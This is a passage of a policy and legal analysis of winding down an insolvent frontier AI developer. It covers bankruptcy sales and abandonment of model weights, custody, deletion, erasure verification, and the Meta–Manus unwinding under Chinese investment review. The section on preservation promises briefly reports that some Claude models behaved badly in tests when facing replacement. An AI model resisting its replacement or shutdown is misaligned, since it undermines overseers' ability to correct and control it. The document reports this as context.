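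Cryptocurrency is the asset in these cases most like model weights, because anyone with the right keys can move it within minutes. But taking a coin deprives the previous holder of it, and the transfer appears on a public ledger. If American and Irish officials each copied Example Group's weights for safekeeping, both would have the whole model, and neither could prove how many further copies the other had made. Courts in the two countries should therefore ban new copies before deciding who owns the existing ones. They should also change the keys before the filing becomes public, given how quickly thieves reached FTX.

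### Whether ordinary insolvency law is enough

None of these three companies had a workable plan for its failure, and insolvency law did not require one. The same is true of AI developers today. Nobody has to prepare the lists of copies, critical users and key engineers until the company is in court, when the people who have this information may be leaving.

Chapter 11 does not put a safety regulator in charge. The US trustee oversees the process, and the judge mostly decides disputes that the parties bring. An AI regulator could appear in court and object to a sale, but the court's calendar and the lenders' deadlines would still determine how quickly the case moved. The court and the lenders are mainly concerned with money. FTX's estate owned about 8% of Anthropic and sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The stake would have been worth many times that at Anthropic's listing in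 November 2026. The estate had good reason to sell, because its creditors wanted cash, but a judge who followed the same logic would also want a failed developer's model sold quickly.

There is a respectable case for leaving the law unchanged. Courts eventually resolved the Lehman, Nortel and FTX insolvencies without a special regime. Judges can approve urgent payments on the first day of a case, attach conditions to a sale, and hold joint hearings with foreign courts. Since 2017, courts in Delaware, New York, England and Singapore have adopted common guidelines for communicating with each other. Even for large financial companies, the US Treasury argued in 2018 that bankruptcy should be the first choice and a government-run resolution the last resort, although it wanted Congress to add a new chapter to the bankruptcy law for them.

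American bankruptcy law has adapted to sensitive data before. When a company wants to sell customers' personal information in breach of its privacy policy, the court appoints a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. The genetic testing company 23andMe held DNA data on about 15 million people when it filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025. The court appointed an ombudsman, and a non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million after promising to respect customers' privacy choices.

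These cases are good evidence that courts can divide money fairly, but much weaker evidence that they can contain something dangerous in the first few days. Nortel's patents were public documents, so nobody had to guard them. 23andMe had months to find a buyer. FTX lost more than $400 million on its first night in Chapter 11. Its customers still did well in the end, but recovering money later would not undo the theft of an AI developer's model weights.

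A modest reform would keep the bankruptcy courts and add an official for model weights, similar to the privacy ombudsman. To be useful in the first few days, this official would need to start on the day of the filing, with authority to freeze all copying and a list, prepared in advance by the developer, of where the copies are.

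## Deciding what happens to the weights

A freeze on copying gives a court time, but somebody must then decide what happens to the weights. A buyer can take them over. A trusted body can take custody of them, which means holding them and perhaps keeping them running. The wind-down team can also store an encrypted copy offline or delete every copy.

A liquidator will normally prefer a sale, because the other outcomes bring in little money. If Example Group's model would sell for $2.0 billion and a court divided the money in proportion to debts, as in Nortel, giving up the sale would cost creditors 20 cents per dollar owed.

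| Outcome | Who can order it | Cost to creditors | Remaining risk | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer to a buyer | A bankruptcy judge, when the company or its trustee asks | Small, though limits on who may bid lower the price | The buyer misuses the weights or lets someone steal them | Inspect the buyer's security before handing anything over |
| Custody by a trusted body | A judge, if creditors agree or someone compensates them; no authority appears to have the power to impose it | Most of the sale price, unless the custodian pays | Theft from the custodian, or misuse by it | Access logs and outside inspections |
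| Offline preservation | The company or trustee, with court approval; a court that needs evidence | A resale value that falls every month, plus guards | Theft of the drive together with its keys | Seals, visits, and a test that the copy still opens |
| Deletion | The company while it is solvent; a court; the US consumer regulator, if the company misused data | The whole sale price | A copy that nobody listed | Sworn statements, key records and audits |

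Every row of the table involves deleting copies of the weights. A buyer who pays for exclusive weights will want the seller's copies deleted, and storing the weights in a vault protects nobody if another copy is still on a cloud company's servers.

### What the company owns

Mostly American rules apply, because Example Group's parent probably owns the weights and would file for bankruptcy in Delaware. A bankrupt company can sell only what it owns, and filing doesn't expand its rights. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that the law protects weights mainly as trade secrets, if at all. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that has cut its security staff to save money may struggle to prove that it took those steps. Creditors therefore have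 a selfish reason to keep paying for security, since a lapse could destroy the weights' legal protection as well as allow them to leak.

Other people's rights in the training data may limit a sale of the weights. Developers license much of their training data, often on terms that forbid passing it on. According to *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026), some data licences also restrict commercial use of anything built with the data, and courts have not yet addressed how those restrictions apply to AI training. Someone could buy Example Group's model and then face a claim from a newspaper archive that had licensed its articles only to the parent.

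Many AI companies have a bigger problem because their product is adapted from another firm's model. Section 365(c)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code generally stops a bankrupt company from transferring a non-exclusive copyright or patent licence unless the licensor agrees. Some courts, including the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, also won't let the company keep such a licence for its own use if it couldn't have transferred it. Example Group trained its main model from scratch, so that model isn't affected, but it could lose a smaller product built on someone else's model.

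Lenders may also have a claim on the weights. An American lender can take a company's intangible property, including trade secrets, as collateral by registering a general description of it. If the property is sold, the lender can bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. If Example Group had pledged its weights for a $2.5 billion loan, the lender could bid $2.0 billion of that debt and take the model without paying any cash. An investment fund with no security team might then hold a frontier model. A judge can restrict such a bid "for cause", but no court appears to have decided whether danger to the public counts as cause.

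There is little case law on any of this. The most prominent AI bankruptcy so far, that of Builder.ai's parent in June 2025, largely concerned allegations that the company had exaggerated what its AI could do. Chafetz and colleagues deliberately leave out companies that both develop and provide their own model, a category that includes every frontier developer.

### Selling a secret in public

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code governs sales of a bankrupt company's assets. In a large case, the company usually finds a first bidder whose offer sets a minimum price. The judge approves rules for an auction, and other bidders sign confidentiality agreements and examine the assets. After the auction, creditors and others can object at a court hearing. The sale order normally gives the buyer the assets free of lenders' claims, which attach to the proceeds instead.

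An open auction is meant to get a good price, but it is risky because the weights lose their value and safety if they leak. The timetable is public, so a thief knows which weeks the staff will be distracted and looking for new jobs. The most likely bidders are competitors, and those who lose the auction keep whatever they learned from it. Even a technical document that seems harmless might describe the training method or the systems that guard the weights.

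Sealing documents helps protect confidential information in the filings, but it doesn't stop bidders from copying the model. The company could let bidders test the model through an ordinary chat interface, on its own machines and with a limit on the number of questions, so that nobody could train a copy on the answers. An independent engineer could confirm that the file for sale is the model the bidders tested. The buyer would receive the weights only after the judge had approved the sale and an inspector had checked the buyer's data centre.

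The sale of 23andMe and its customers' DNA data is the nearest precedent. Besides the privacy ombudsman, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, took part in the case. Baker Donelson reports that the court ruled that state privacy laws still applied to a bankruptcy sale, and that the relevant privacy policy was the formal one in force on the day of the filing, not every promise the company had ever made on its website.

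By the same reasoning, a state law on who may hold frontier weights would limit a bankruptcy sale, but no state appears to have one. The Bankruptcy Code's ombudsman rule covers only personal information, so it would apply to Example Group's records of customer conversations. It would probably not apply to the weights, even though models can memorise some personal details in training.

The 23andMe auction is less reassuring about how a court picks the buyer. Regeneron, a drug company, won the first round with a bid of $256 million, but the co-founder's non-profit got the business by offering $305 million in a further round. Customers who preferred the non-profit were lucky that it could also pay more. In an auction for model weights, the safest bidder might be a public laboratory with a tenth of a rival's budget. Judges can accept the "best" offer instead of the highest, but by "best" they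 usually mean the offer most likely to be paid.

A sale might also leave copies with existing partners. Under section 365(n), if a bankrupt company drops a licence it has granted, the licensee can keep its rights as they stood when the company filed for bankruptcy, if it keeps paying royalties. It generally can't demand updates or repairs. Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret weights would probably qualify, while a contract for access to a running service might not. If one of Example Group's cloud companies had a licence to the weights themselves, bankruptcy law alone would not make it delete its copies after a sale or a closure.

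Some customers also want escrow, in which an independent agent holds a copy of the weights and releases it if the developer becomes insolvent. This could keep a hospital's service running, but it also creates another copy and releases it when the developer has the least control. The map of copies should include any escrow agent, and the contract should let a regulator delay the release.

### Walking away from dangerous property

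An American trustee who can't find a buyer may ask to abandon the weights. Section 554 lets a trustee give up property that is a burden or has little value, so that creditors don't pay to maintain it. The weights of a two-year-old model that cost money to secure every month could qualify.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited a bankruptcy trustee's power to abandon property in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). The bankrupt company, Quanta, had left more than 70,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, which are highly toxic carcinogens, in leaking containers in New York. The trustee abandoned the site, whose mortgages exceeded its value, then removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million on the cleanup.

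The majority held that a bankruptcy judge cannot allow abandonment without conditions that adequately protect public health and safety. It called this exception narrow. The law that the trustee would break must aim to prevent "imminent and identifiable harm", and a speculative future violation isn't enough. The majority also drew support from 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), which requires a trustee to manage property under the laws of the state where it is located, as an owner would have to. But it accepted that this statute does not directly govern abandonment.

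The best argument for applying *Midlantic* to weights rests on the facts about the guards. The majority objected that abandonment had made existing dangers worse by ending the security that kept people out, and leaving a drive of weights unguarded would do the same. The hazard might be easy to identify, since developers publish tests of what their models can do in cyberattacks or biology. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* that abandonment is subject to "generally applicable law safeguarding public health and safety". On that view, ordinary public nuisance law might be enough to limit the abandonment of weights, without a statute on AI.

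Even the four dissenters left open a possible exception for an emergency that only the trustee could prevent. They mentioned the government's example of dynamite on a furnace in a schoolhouse basement. A trustee with the only set of encryption keys could be in a similar position.

The opposing argument starts from the decision's wording, which refers to a state "statute or regulation" that protects the public from identified hazards. No state appears to have one about storing weights. The oil was already leaking, whereas a drive harms nobody until someone steals it, finds chips to run the model and misuses it. A court could reasonably call that harm speculative. Section 959(b) adds little because it only applies the law that already binds an owner. For a server in Texas, that means Texas law, and the training site in the Emirates isn't in any American state.

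California's SB 53 is the closest thing to a relevant statute. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. California could argue that a trustee who dismissed the security staff would be breaking that law. The trustee could answer that the law left the details to the developer, and that the duty ends once revenue has fallen far enough.

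The dissenters argued mainly that Congress had written no such exception into section 554. They also objected that forcing a clean-up would put the state's finances ahead of other creditors. They thought a trustee could almost always warn the authorities and let them step in. That is reasonable where a city has a fire department and a budget for clean-ups. But no agency currently has the job of guarding an insolvent company's AI model, so a warning might reach nobody who could act on it.

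A judge could probably rely on *Midlantic* to make a trustee keep the guards for a few weeks while an authority found a place for the weights, since such an order would cost little and be close to what that case decided. It would be much harder to use the case to make creditors fund years of custody, or to delete weights that a lender has a claim on. Lawmakers could remove most of the doubt with a short statute that names unsecured frontier weights as a hazard and requires whoever holds them to guard them.

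### Custody and offline storage

A custodian needs better security than most organisations have. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for data centres that could protect a trained model from the most capable governments while running it. The design divides the computers into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Such a site has to be purpose-built, so an insolvent developer couldn't set one up in its last months.

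Each obvious custodian for the weights has a drawback. A national laboratory has guards and cleared staff, but its government might start using the model for its own purposes, and other countries would expect it to. A cloud company already has the chips, but it may also be a creditor, competitor or bidder with good reason to study the weights. A non-profit might have the fewest conflicts of interest but the weakest security.

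The custody agreement therefore matters as much as the choice of custodian. It could let named hospitals use the model for three months, ban further training, give inspectors from two countries access to the logs, and require deletion of the weights on a fixed date unless a court postpones it. Without a fixed date, the custodian could easily end up keeping the weights permanently.

Offline preservation is simpler, because nobody needs to run the model. Staff encrypt the weights, put them on a drive with no network connection and lock the drive in a vault. They can split the encryption key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it. The parts can go to people who don't work for each other, such as a court officer, a regulator and a former head of security. A thief would then need the drive and three parts of the key. Drives fail, so staff should probably keep a copy on a second drive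 in another building.

Keeping the weights offline postpones the decision, but creditors lose money in the meantime. If the price of Example Group's $2.0 billion model keeps halving every six months, the model would be worth $0.5 billion after a year. The danger may also fall, since an exceptional model may be ordinary by the time a decision is made. But a thief could still use it for the same dangerous purposes as when it was new.

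### Deleting every copy

Deleting a model takes five steps:

1. List every copy, including half-trained and compressed versions, versions adapted for customers, and anything in escrow.
2. Revoke access and destroy the encryption keys. An encrypted backup is unreadable without its key. This doesn't stop a copy that is already running, because the weights are decrypted in the chips' memory, and a cloud company may have its own key.
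3. Erase the copies. Cutting the power clears the chips' memory, but staff must overwrite or shred the drives. They should save the access logs first, because the logs may be the only evidence of an earlier theft.
4. Get a signed confirmation from every cloud company, licensee and escrow agent, naming each location and its backups.
5. Audit the result by inspecting a sample of drives and comparing the list with storage bills and transfer records.

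The FTC already has a template for much of this, from cases in which companies trained models on data they should not have used. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition on its customers. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it had 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. Within 60 days it had to identify every recipient outside the company and government, tell each one to delete the images and models, and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid was bankrupt at the time, so the settlement also needed the bankruptcy court's approval, according to the FTC.

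The template depends on companies telling the truth. The order required Rite Aid to demand confirmations from others, but not to obtain them. In April 2026, the facial-recognition company Clarifai told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted models trained on photos from the dating site OkCupid. It did not answer questions about how many models there had been, according to CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. A former FTC official complained in The New Republic's *Trump’s FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* that the agency's settlement with OkCupid had not ordered the models' deletion.

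The agency also seems less keen on the remedy than it was. In 2023 an FTC official called it a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", Law360 reported, although he kept all options open. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has no evident power to order a model deleted just because the model is dangerous.

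### Proving that a machine is empty

Researchers are working on ways to check erasure without relying on the company's word. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc et al., 2024) describes a protocol that makes a device fill its memory with new data and then prove that the data is there. If the new data fills the memory, no old data can remain.

In *Memory Wipes*, the engineer samdorey tested a version of this on Nvidia H200 chips. The inspector sends the machine a starting number, and the machine fills its memory with a long series of numbers calculated from it. Each number depends on earlier ones, so the machine can't skip ahead. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A cheat who had kept the weights and deleted some of the numbers would have to recalculate any missing number in that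 time. The main processor could do about 40,900 steps in a millisecond, so samdorey designed the calculation to need at least 65,536. The short deadline also prevents the machine from fetching the answer from a distant computer.

If the method were scaled up to a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, wiping the memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's 15 terabytes of disk storage as well could take more than 24 hours, because the drives are slow to write to. The inspector must also wipe all connected machines at once, or the operator could move the weights between them ahead of the test.

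The program that does the wiping has to occupy a small amount of memory, which samdorey expects to get below one gibibyte (about a billion bytes). That is roughly a thousandth of a one-terabyte model, so a single tray couldn't hide much, but a site with a thousand trays could in principle hide the whole model in pieces. Network switches also have memory, and samdorey has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

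For most wind-downs, cutting the power and shredding the drives while an inspector watches would be quicker than proving that the weights were erased. Proof of erasure is more useful when the owner wants to keep the hardware, as a cloud company would, or when the inspector can't visit.

Neither method can show that there are no copies of the weights elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that data centres may be hidden or dispersed, and describes methods for checking rules on large-scale AI as nascent. Records made before the wind-down would help more than any test at the end. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping a data centre's network to capture evidence of what its computers did. The operator would keep the records and give the inspector only a digital fingerprint of them, which would let the inspector detect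 whether the operator had later altered them. If the taps covered outgoing traffic, similar records might reveal that a terabyte of data had left the data centre, and when.

### One copy out of twelve

Suppose a court orders Example Group to delete all twelve copies of its weights. Staff erase the copy in Texas and both backups. The owner of the site in the Emirates lets an inspector in once someone has paid the rent. Two of the cloud companies confirm that they have erased five serving copies between them. The third confirms that it has erased two of its three copies but can't account for the last one, because a local partner ran that data centre and has stopped answering letters.

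The court now has confirmation that eleven of the twelve copies have been deleted. But the missing copy is a complete model, and whoever holds it can make as many more as they like. The deletions so far have reduced the number of places a thief could try without eliminating the model.

The wind-down team would have to assume that the copy could still be used. It could destroy any key that the copy still needs, ask the authorities in that country to secure the servers, and keep some security staff on the payroll. It should also warn anyone who has relied on the deletion. A buyer who had agreed to pay $2.0 billion for exclusive weights would have good reason to ask for some of the money back.

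Even if all twelve locations confirmed that they had deleted the weights, a copy might survive. If each confirmation were independently 99% likely to be correct, the chance of all twelve being correct would be about 89%. At 95% each, it would be 54%. If a copy had survived at one location, an auditor who inspected three of the twelve at random would have a one in four chance of choosing that location. With so few locations, the auditor should visit all of them and use sampling only for the drives inside each building.

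### Weights that are already public

None of this works for weights that a developer has published. People download them to private computers, other websites host them, and engineers adapt them and publish the results under new names. The developer has no key to revoke and no list of who has copies. If Amazon wanted to withdraw Ergo, it could take down its download page and stop offering the model to cloud customers, but copies elsewhere would keep working.

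The licence for a published model may still have some value, because a liquidator could sell the right to enforce its terms. Baker Donelson notes that such licences often restrict how people may use the model or how many monthly users a product may have. Large companies would probably comply with these restrictions, but criminal groups would not.

Publication is therefore the one outcome a wind-down team should rule out at the start for any weights that are still secret. It would also bring creditors almost nothing. Someone will probably suggest it, perhaps as a gift to science or because staff don't want their work to disappear. The court's first order could forbid it, along with any other copying.

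### Evidence and promises to preserve

Deletion can also conflict with the duty to keep evidence. A copyright owner suing Example Group might need the model to prove that it repeats protected text, and a regulator investigating an accident might want to test it. American courts can penalise a party that destroys relevant evidence. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial-recognition models on its users' pictures, allows for this. It gave the company 90 days to delete the models but let it keep whatever the law or a pending lawsuit required. Everalbum had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and delete it within 30 days after the obligation ended.

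A court could apply the same idea to Example Group by sealing one copy offline and deleting the other eleven. But lawsuits can last for years, and new ones may start before the old ones finish. The parties could instead agree on a set of tests, have an independent expert run them on the sealed copy and record the results, and then ask the judge for permission to delete it.

Some developers have promised to preserve their models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model that is publicly released or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic explained that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, that some users value particular models, and that researchers can learn from old ones. Its most speculative reason was that models might have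 morally relevant preferences about being retired. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Claude Opus 3, which the company withdrew on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

Claude's constitution sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic also says it will try to preserve the models' weights even if the company ceases to exist. It makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them.

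That exception removes any direct conflict with a deletion order. The conflict with creditors remains, because a public statement of this kind is probably not a contract, and a bankruptcy trustee could decline to spend money on it. The sums would be small for retired models, which have little resale value. Creditors would lose mainly the cost of a vault and its guards, which a founder or a charity could cover. The newest model is a harder case, because creditors would want to sell it, a regulator might want it deleted, and the company's promise would be a reason to keep it.

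A developer that promises never to delete old models also has more weights to guard each year, and a wind-down team would have to find all of them. If Anthropic wants its older models to outlast the company, it would do better to choose a custodian and set money aside while it is financially healthy than to leave the matter to a trustee.

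## Selling or separating a business when governments object

A bankruptcy judge can approve the sale of a failed developer but can't make other governments accept the buyer. Many countries screen foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and some can undo a purchase months after it closes. China did this in 2026, when it ordered Meta to give up Manus, which makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. Manus's return to independence is the best available record of companies separating an AI business across borders on a government's orders, though Manus isn't a frontier developer, because its agents have relied on models that other companies trained.

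### How Meta came to own Manus

Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, began in Wuhan and Beijing. When it released Manus in March 2025, Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models had surprised Silicon Valley, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Other Chinese start-ups have made the same move to reach foreign investors and avoid conflicting Chinese and American rules.

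Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. The Wall Street Journal put the price at more than $2 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, and Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

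In March, Chinese officials summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from travelling abroad, according to the news site Catenaa. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* also mentions travel restrictions but treats them as unconfirmed. Both founders attended a product launch in Singapore in September, so any ban had ended by then.

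### The order of 27 April

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition in a single sentence, without giving reasons, and told the parties to undo it. O'Melveny says this was the first time China had reversed a completed deal under its 2021 Foreign Investment Security Review Measures.

The measures apply to direct and indirect foreign investment in China. A foreign investor must file before taking control of a business in certain sectors, including important internet services and key technologies. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that control can mean owning more than half the shares or being able to materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. If the authorities prohibit a deal, they can order the investor to sell its shares or restore the situation that existed before the purchase.

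China's other laws were less useful for this. As O'Melveny explains, export controls and data rules could restrict what Manus sent abroad but couldn't change who owned the company. A merger review would have taken longer and required evidence of harm to competition and a published decision giving reasons.

China undid Meta's purchase of Manus even though Manus was based in Singapore, which suggests that China was looking beyond the corporate structure to the Chinese business underneath. O'Melveny takes the order's wording as a sign of this too, because it refers to Meta's acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than to a particular company. That reading would answer the objection, which Meta could have raised, that buying a Singapore-based company was not an investment in China. The wording is weaker evidence than the reversal of the sale, though, because "project" may just mean the deal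 itself. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, translates the phrase as "the Manus acquisition project".

Zhou thinks the authorities cared about where the technology, staff and data had come from. They could also put pressure on the parties. Two founders were reportedly unable to leave China, and Chinese advertisers supplied about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" but went along with the separation.

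### Separating the two companies

When China ordered the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, Meta had owned the company for four months and had reportedly absorbed its employees, executives and technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

The two companies began by cutting access. From the start of June, Manus staff could no longer use Meta's internal data systems, and Meta's staff could no longer use Manus for internal projects, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Meta's staff were told in a memo to move their existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems, so Meta seems to have kept the work they had done with Manus.

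Manus then announced, in *A Note to Our Users* (11 August 2026), that it would delete data that certain users had generated since the day Meta bought the company. Those users had until the morning of 23 August to back up their data. They lost access for two days while Manus deleted it, and could upload their backups from 25 August. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements "in specific jurisdictions" but did not name the jurisdictions. It also cancelled and refunded some subscriptions that had begun under Meta's ownership, according to Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage*.

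Users could restore the same data, so the purpose was presumably to stop Meta from passing it directly to the new owners. The method worked for users' own documents, though anyone who missed the notice would have lost their work. On 1 September, 127 days after the order, Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge.

Knowledge was harder to take back, because no ban can make Meta's engineers forget what they learned from Manus, as Tom's Hardware (2026) pointed out in June. At the time, Meta had not said how it would show the NDRC that it had removed the technology. An inspector could search Meta's code for passages copied from Manus, but would probably miss a design that an engineer had remembered and rewritten. Meta has since released a personal agent, Muse, that competes with a new Manus app, but many companies make similar agents, so this is not evidence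 of copying.

### Who paid for the separation

To undo the sale, someone had to repay Meta. Meta had already paid the former shareholders, who had no evident duty to return the money. The founders considered raising about $1 billion from outside investors. Several former shareholders, including the Chinese internet company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG, eventually bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) cites a report by the news agency AFP that the founders also took part. No public account shows how much each contributed.

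Benchmark, an American venture capital firm that was Manus's largest shareholder before Meta, did not take part. Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and is now the largest shareholder. Caixin Global attributed this to one unnamed person close to Manus, so it is likely but not certain.

Meta roughly recovered what it paid for Manus but gave up any gain. It had bought the company for about 20 times annualised revenue, which was then $100 million. By June, revenue had reportedly reached $500 million, so the buyback price was only four times revenue. In October, Manus raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Boursorama mentions earlier reports of a $4 billion valuation, which Manus hasn't confirmed.

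Manus was unusually easy to separate because it was growing quickly, its former shareholders had just received a large sum in cash, and Meta could wait. An insolvent developer would have none of these advantages.

### What applies to a frontier developer

The differences in technology matter even more. If Meta had bought a frontier developer, it could have kept a copy of the weights after returning the company, and it is rich enough to run the model at full scale.

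Access was reportedly cut at the start of June, five weeks after the order, and that delay would also have been dangerous. If staff on both sides kept their access during that time, someone could have copied a frontier model many times. An authority that orders a separation should therefore freeze copying the same day, as a court should in an insolvency.

If a developer's founders, researchers or early technology came from one country, that country may still take an interest in a sale after the developer moves its headquarters abroad. A liquidator should therefore ask where the model's technology came from before inviting bids.

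### Other governments' vetoes

A distressed seller could face several reviews of the same deal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments, can recommend that the president block a purchase. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, a minister can block one. In the EU, national governments decide, and the European Commission and other member states can comment.

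| Place | What triggers a review | Main time limits | Urgent sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Foreign control of a US business, or a smaller stake with special rights in one that has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data | 45 days, then up to 45 more, then 15 for the president; an extra 15 in extraordinary circumstances | The rules cover bankruptcy sales and set no shorter limit for them |
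| United Kingdom | A buyer of any nationality passing 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a listed sector, which includes some kinds of AI; the minister can also call in other deals, including purchases of technology | 30 working days, then 30, then up to 45 more | Officials can hurry, but the Act doesn't oblige them to |
| EU | Depends on national law; usually a non-EU buyer taking control of a sensitive business | Other countries and the Commission normally have 35 days to comment; Ireland's minister has 90 days, extendable to 135 | A government can decide early if its own security requires it, but not because the seller is short of money |
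| China | Foreign investment in a military-related sector, or foreign control in another important one | 15 working days, then 30, then 60, which the authorities can extend | No separate procedure in the measures |

The EU's rules are about to become more uniform. In December 2025, its legislators agreed on a replacement law that requires every member state to screen foreign purchases in certain technologies, including AI.

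American competition law shortens the usual waiting period before a large merger from 30 days to 15 for a sale in bankruptcy, unless the authorities ask for more information. CFIUS has no equivalent shorter timeline for bankruptcy sales. A foreign lender that seizes a developer's business after a default may also need a CFIUS review.

Governments can attach conditions instead of blocking a deal. A123 Systems, an American battery maker, filed for bankruptcy in October 2012, and the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction for most of its business that December. CFIUS cleared the purchase in January 2013. An American firm had bought A123's defence contracts separately, which removed one of the main objections. Dividing a frontier developer this way would be harder, because military and civilian customers may use the same model weights.

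### Three bidders for Example Group

Suppose Example Group's parent is insolvent and offers the whole business for sale, including the weights and the UK research company. The bids are invented:

| Bidder | Offer | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An Emirati state fund | $2.4bn | The United States blocks it, because a foreign government would control the weights |
| An American data company | $2.0bn | Britain blocks it from buying the UK company, and it doesn't want the model without the researchers |
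| A rival American developer | $1.5bn | CFIUS has no role, but competition authorities fear losing one of the few frontier developers |

If the seller waits for each answer before turning to the next bidder, the American review could take 105 days and the British one 105 working days, or about 147 calendar days. The seller might therefore not reach the rival for about 252 days. If offers halve every six months, as the model's price does, the rival's $1.5 billion offer would have fallen to about $0.6 billion by then.

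Example Group would run out of money before the sale closed. Keeping all its customers during the sale would require about $700 million a month for serving, essential staff, security and advisers. Its $2.5 billion in unpledged cash, including the cash in Ireland and Singapore, would last about three and a half months if customers paid nothing. It would have almost no cash left by the end of the first review.

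Running the reviews at the same time would help. The seller could sign conditional contracts with a winner and two backup bidders and ask each authority to review all three deals at once. The reviews would take about 147 days, and the rival's offer would still be worth about $0.9 billion. The bidders would have to pay for reviews of deals that might never happen, so the seller might need to promise to cover some of their costs. The seller would still need more cash, perhaps from customers' payments or a lender.

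The rival could argue that a merger does no extra harm if the company would otherwise disappear. American authorities accept this "failing firm" defence only if the company can neither pay its debts nor reorganise and has made a genuine effort to find a buyer that would harm competition less. The two vetoes would be evidence of that effort. But the authorities count any offer above the assets' liquidation value as a reasonable alternative, so a bid far below the rival's from a cloud company with no frontier model could defeat the defence.

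The rival is also a domestic buyer only in the United States. It would be a foreign buyer in Ireland, and Britain reviews buyers of every nationality. The liquidator might therefore sell the rival only the parent's assets and exclude the UK and Irish companies, along with their employees and customers, which would lower the price. Without such a sale, the options would again be custody, storage or deletion.

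### Hiring the staff and licensing the model

A firm can hire a company's most important people and pay to license its technology instead of buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, but Inflection stayed an independent company. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models.

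Vaithyanathan found that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight transactions between AI companies and large technology firms since late 2023, and that nearly all fell outside merger law. Most merger laws depend on whether one company gains control over another's strategic decisions, and influence like Microsoft's over OpenAI can fall short of that. Some advisory firms now describe deal structure as a main way to manage the risk of a merger review.

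The Inflection deal shows that the gap is only partial. Brazil ordered a review under a power to examine deals below its usual revenue thresholds, because it thought the deal resembled an ordinary acquisition in substance. Britain's competition authority treated the hiring and the licence together as a merger, but cleared the deal because it expected little harm to competition. The EU closed its case after member states withdrew their requests for a review.

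Vaithyanathan accepts that a merger-law standard broad enough to cover all such influence would also cover ordinary investment. Foreign investment law may already reach some of these arrangements. China's definition of control includes influence over a company's staff and technology, and Britain can review the purchase of a licence. But a competition authority would look for harm to competition and a security reviewer would look for a hostile buyer, so neither would necessarily check who would protect the old company's servers.

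This kind of deal is attractive to a developer in trouble because it is quick. If Example Group's parent signed one shortly before filing for bankruptcy, the rival would get the engineers it wanted within days. The creditors might get very little, because the money the rival spent on hiring would go to the engineers. A trustee can ask an American court to undo a transfer made in the two years before the filing if the company was insolvent and received less than reasonable value. The court might cancel an underpriced licence on this basis, but it couldn't order the engineers to return.

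### A company with duties and no staff

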